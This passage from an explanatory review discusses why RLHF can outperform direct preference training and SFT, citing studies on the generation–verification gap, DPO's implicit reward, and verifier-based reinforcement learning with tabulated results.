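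A reward model with billions of parameters could also represent very complicated rules, and the theorem assumes that it can represent exactly as many as the language model. Swamy and colleagues point to evidence that large neural networks nevertheless tend to learn simple functions first, without needing more data than small networks. If so, training doesn't search 𝓡 evenly. It effectively looks in a smaller set of simple rewards, 𝓡_simple, and reinforcement learning then looks only among the models that are best for one of those rewards, Π(𝓡_simple). Under assumptions like those of the earlier theorems, they prove that

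π_RLHF = the model in Π(𝓡_simple) that makes the comparisons most probable

Both routes still maximise likelihood, but the direct one searches all of Π.

One might expect the direct fit to find the simple rule as well, since a language model's log probabilities also define a reward. The difficulty is that a language model must score an answer one token at a time. In the ideal model, the logit of a token is, up to a constant, its value:

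Q(token) = log Σ exp(r(x, y))

The sum covers every complete answer that begins with the text so far followed by that token. To give "89" a high value as the first number, the model must already have computed that 97 completes the answer, which requires factoring 8,633. A reward model receives both numbers, so it only has to multiply them.

"Simple" here means easy for a neural network to learn from examples. A person may easily tell which of two condolence notes is warmer even though the rule behind that choice is very complicated. This gap is therefore separate from whether people find judging easier than writing.

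### Making the gap smaller

Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the reward model to show that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the summariser chose the best of several summaries about as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging is simpler, but noise in the data could have the same effect. Labelers in the original study agreed only about 72% of the time, which limits how much a larger reward model can improve the results.

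The more interesting tests removed the gap on purpose. If the explanation is right, online training should then lose its advantage.

In one test, the models wrote two-word summaries, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53. Summaries this short need almost no planning, so writing one should be about as easy as judging one. GPT-4o wrote and compared the training summaries because no human comparisons of two-word summaries existed. Online training improved the DPO model's win rate by about one percentage point at most.

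In the other test, the researchers made judging harder by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. A judge needs the reference for each post to compute this score exactly, and a model that had the reference could copy it. Online training didn't improve the score, but a second pass of ordinary DPO raised it slightly, so the model still had room to improve.

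The hypothesis predicted both results in advance, which counts in its favour. But both tests changed more than the gap. A two-word summary leaves less room for improvement, whatever the method. With ROUGE-L, the reward model had to predict the wording of a reference it wasn't given, so its rankings may have been poor. Training on poor rankings wouldn't help, whatever the reason for them.

If the hypothesis is right, the advantage should also disappear with enough comparisons, because the data would eventually determine the right way of answering everywhere. The experiments showed no sign of this. Swamy and colleagues reply that 93,000 comparisons are still too few, which may be true but makes this prediction hard to test. They claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

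### Models that can judge but not answer

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of this account. They agree that a language model's log probabilities are a worse way to judge answers than a separate score, but deny that this is because the language model must also learn to produce right answers.

Their argument rests on the fact that comparisons fix only ratios. DPO's reward depends on how much training has changed an answer's probability, so a model can judge perfectly while right answers remain extremely rare. If right answers must score at least δ higher than wrong ones, they prove that this is possible with

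π(right answers | x) ≤ π_ref(right answers | x) × exp(δ/β)

With δ = 1 and β = 0.5, the factor is 7.4. If the original model wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained model could judge answers perfectly and still write a correct one only about once in 135 million attempts.

Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Computer scientists widely believe that finding such a route is much harder than checking one. The researchers trained Pythia-1B on pairs of valid and invalid routes, using either a separate score or DPO's reward. On new networks, the separate score was higher for the valid route 98.0% of the time, and DPO's reward was higher for it 99.3% of the time. The model trained with DPO's reward produced no valid routes, even for the networks it had trained on.

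They attribute the usual weakness of DPO's reward to its dependence on particular words. Raising the probability of "I was so sorry to hear about your mother" may leave the probability of "I'm very sad to learn of your mother's death" unchanged, or even lower it. A separate score is computed from the model's internal representation of the text, which is likely to be similar for both sentences. In tests with six language models, the separate score usually did better when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. When they switched to mathematics or code instead, DPO's reward did as well or better.

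This weakens Swamy and colleagues' explanation of why the whole-text score was more accurate, but the reason for using a reward model remains. The network experiment is an extreme case in which direct training on comparisons produced a model that was excellent at judging answers but useless at writing them. Reinforcement learning would probably have failed there too, since a model that never writes a valid route never receives a reward.

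The gap can also vary between questions. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, had a model answer each reasoning problem many times and then check its own candidate answers. Checking improved on a majority vote by more than five percentage points in the best case, on problems where the model's answers disagreed most, but it made almost no difference where the model was moderately or very confident.

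### What carries over to written targets

In all of Swamy and colleagues' experiments, both methods learned from comparisons, so the results don't show whether a model learns more from a comparison than from a demonstration. The researchers say that similar arguments apply to SFT, and cite studies that learn a reward from demonstrations, including Sun and van der Schaar's. By this analogy, a model might learn what makes a note good from a few hundred good notes, and then write better notes than it would if it were trained to copy them.

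That is plausible, but they did not test it experimentally, and the linear SPIN result shows that one obvious way of adding the model's own samples to SFT changes nothing on average.

### SFT against automatic checkers

Other evidence comes from training with programs that check answers, but these programs differ from labelers who compare answers. A checker marks each answer on its own and gives the same mark every time. It can also mark every answer the model writes, so developers don't need to fit a reward model that might be wrong about unusual answers. But checkers work only where a program can tell whether an answer is good, which excludes condolence notes. Experiments with checkers therefore compare learning from target responses with learning from the model's own marked attempts, and don't test the value of human comparisons.

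In the best known of these, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then changed the rules. One was a card game in which the model combines four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was navigating a city. The model gave directions such as "north" in training, but had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the rules. Each task had a text version and a version with images.

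| Task under the new rules | Before further training | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The navigation scores are for single steps. The model's score probably fell from 80.8% to 1.3% because every target had used compass directions, so it kept answering "north" when the prompt asked for "left" or "right". Getting worse at navigation would not alone explain so large a fall. Reinforcement learning also used only the old rules but didn't have this effect. However, its gains in the card game were small, and it started from a model already trained with SFT, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to keep the answers in a usable format. Their checker also gave the model written feedback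 on its errors and let it try again.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that SFT usually generalises less well than reinforcement learning, but proposes filtering the training data to narrow the gap. It also notes that fairly small models can reason better after SFT on another model's answers than after reinforcement learning, as those trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers did.

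*RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether checkers are easier to supply than answers. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 418 small programs that generate puzzles and check solutions, then used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 16,000 of the puzzles. In two other versions of the experiment, Claude supplied a reference answer for each puzzle, either by writing code to compute it or by reasoning in words, and the Qwen model earned a reward for matching that answer.

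| Source of the reward | Score on BIG-Bench Hard | Score on a harder version |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 65.9 | 11.2 |
| Code that checks the solution | 75.2 | 14.6 |
| Code that computes the answer | 74.9 | 14.2 |
| An answer reasoned out in words | 68.8 | 14.3 |

He and colleagues present this as evidence of a generation–verification gap. But code that computes the answer did almost as well as code that checks it, so most of the benefit seems to come from using code at all. In their main example, where the task is to find the path across a grid with the lowest total, the checker solves the puzzle and compares the results. On the harder test, the three sources of reward gave nearly the same results. None of the versions used SFT, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would do if trained on Claude's written solutions as targets.

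Sagtani and Garg (2026) did compare the two in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They built 1,877 artificial problems about failed training runs. Each problem includes a run's settings and logs, and the model must name the fault, calculate certain quantities and correct the settings. A program scores each part, and the total falls between 0 and 1.

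In a pilot, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.311 on the hard problems before training. After 15 steps of reinforcement learning it scored 0.314, and after one pass through 1,200 demonstrations it scored 0.785. The researchers then changed their question to what reinforcement learning adds after SFT, and recorded the change in writing before the main experiment.

| Training | Hard problems | Problems with unfamiliar wording and settings |
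|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| Reinforcement learning alone, 60 steps | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT alone, two passes | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.830 | 0.858 |

On the types of hard problem chosen in advance for the test, reinforcement learning added 0.22 percentage points to the SFT score (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51), which is not a detectable gain. On the unfamiliar problems it added 0.33 points (interval 0.02 to 0.68), so there was probably a real but very small improvement.

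Sagtani and Garg suggest a reason. Their algorithm has the model answer each problem eight times and rewards the answers that score above the group's average. If all eight score 0.75, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem. After SFT, the model tended to repeat the same mistakes. On 95 of the 160 hard problems that it hadn't fully solved, three separate attempts got identical scores.

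The experiment used one small model, one training run per method and only 60 steps of reinforcement learning, so a longer run might find more. It also favoured SFT, as the researchers acknowledge, because the program that created each problem had planted the fault and could write a perfect target with no extra work. An engineer looking at a real failed run would have to find the fault before writing anything.
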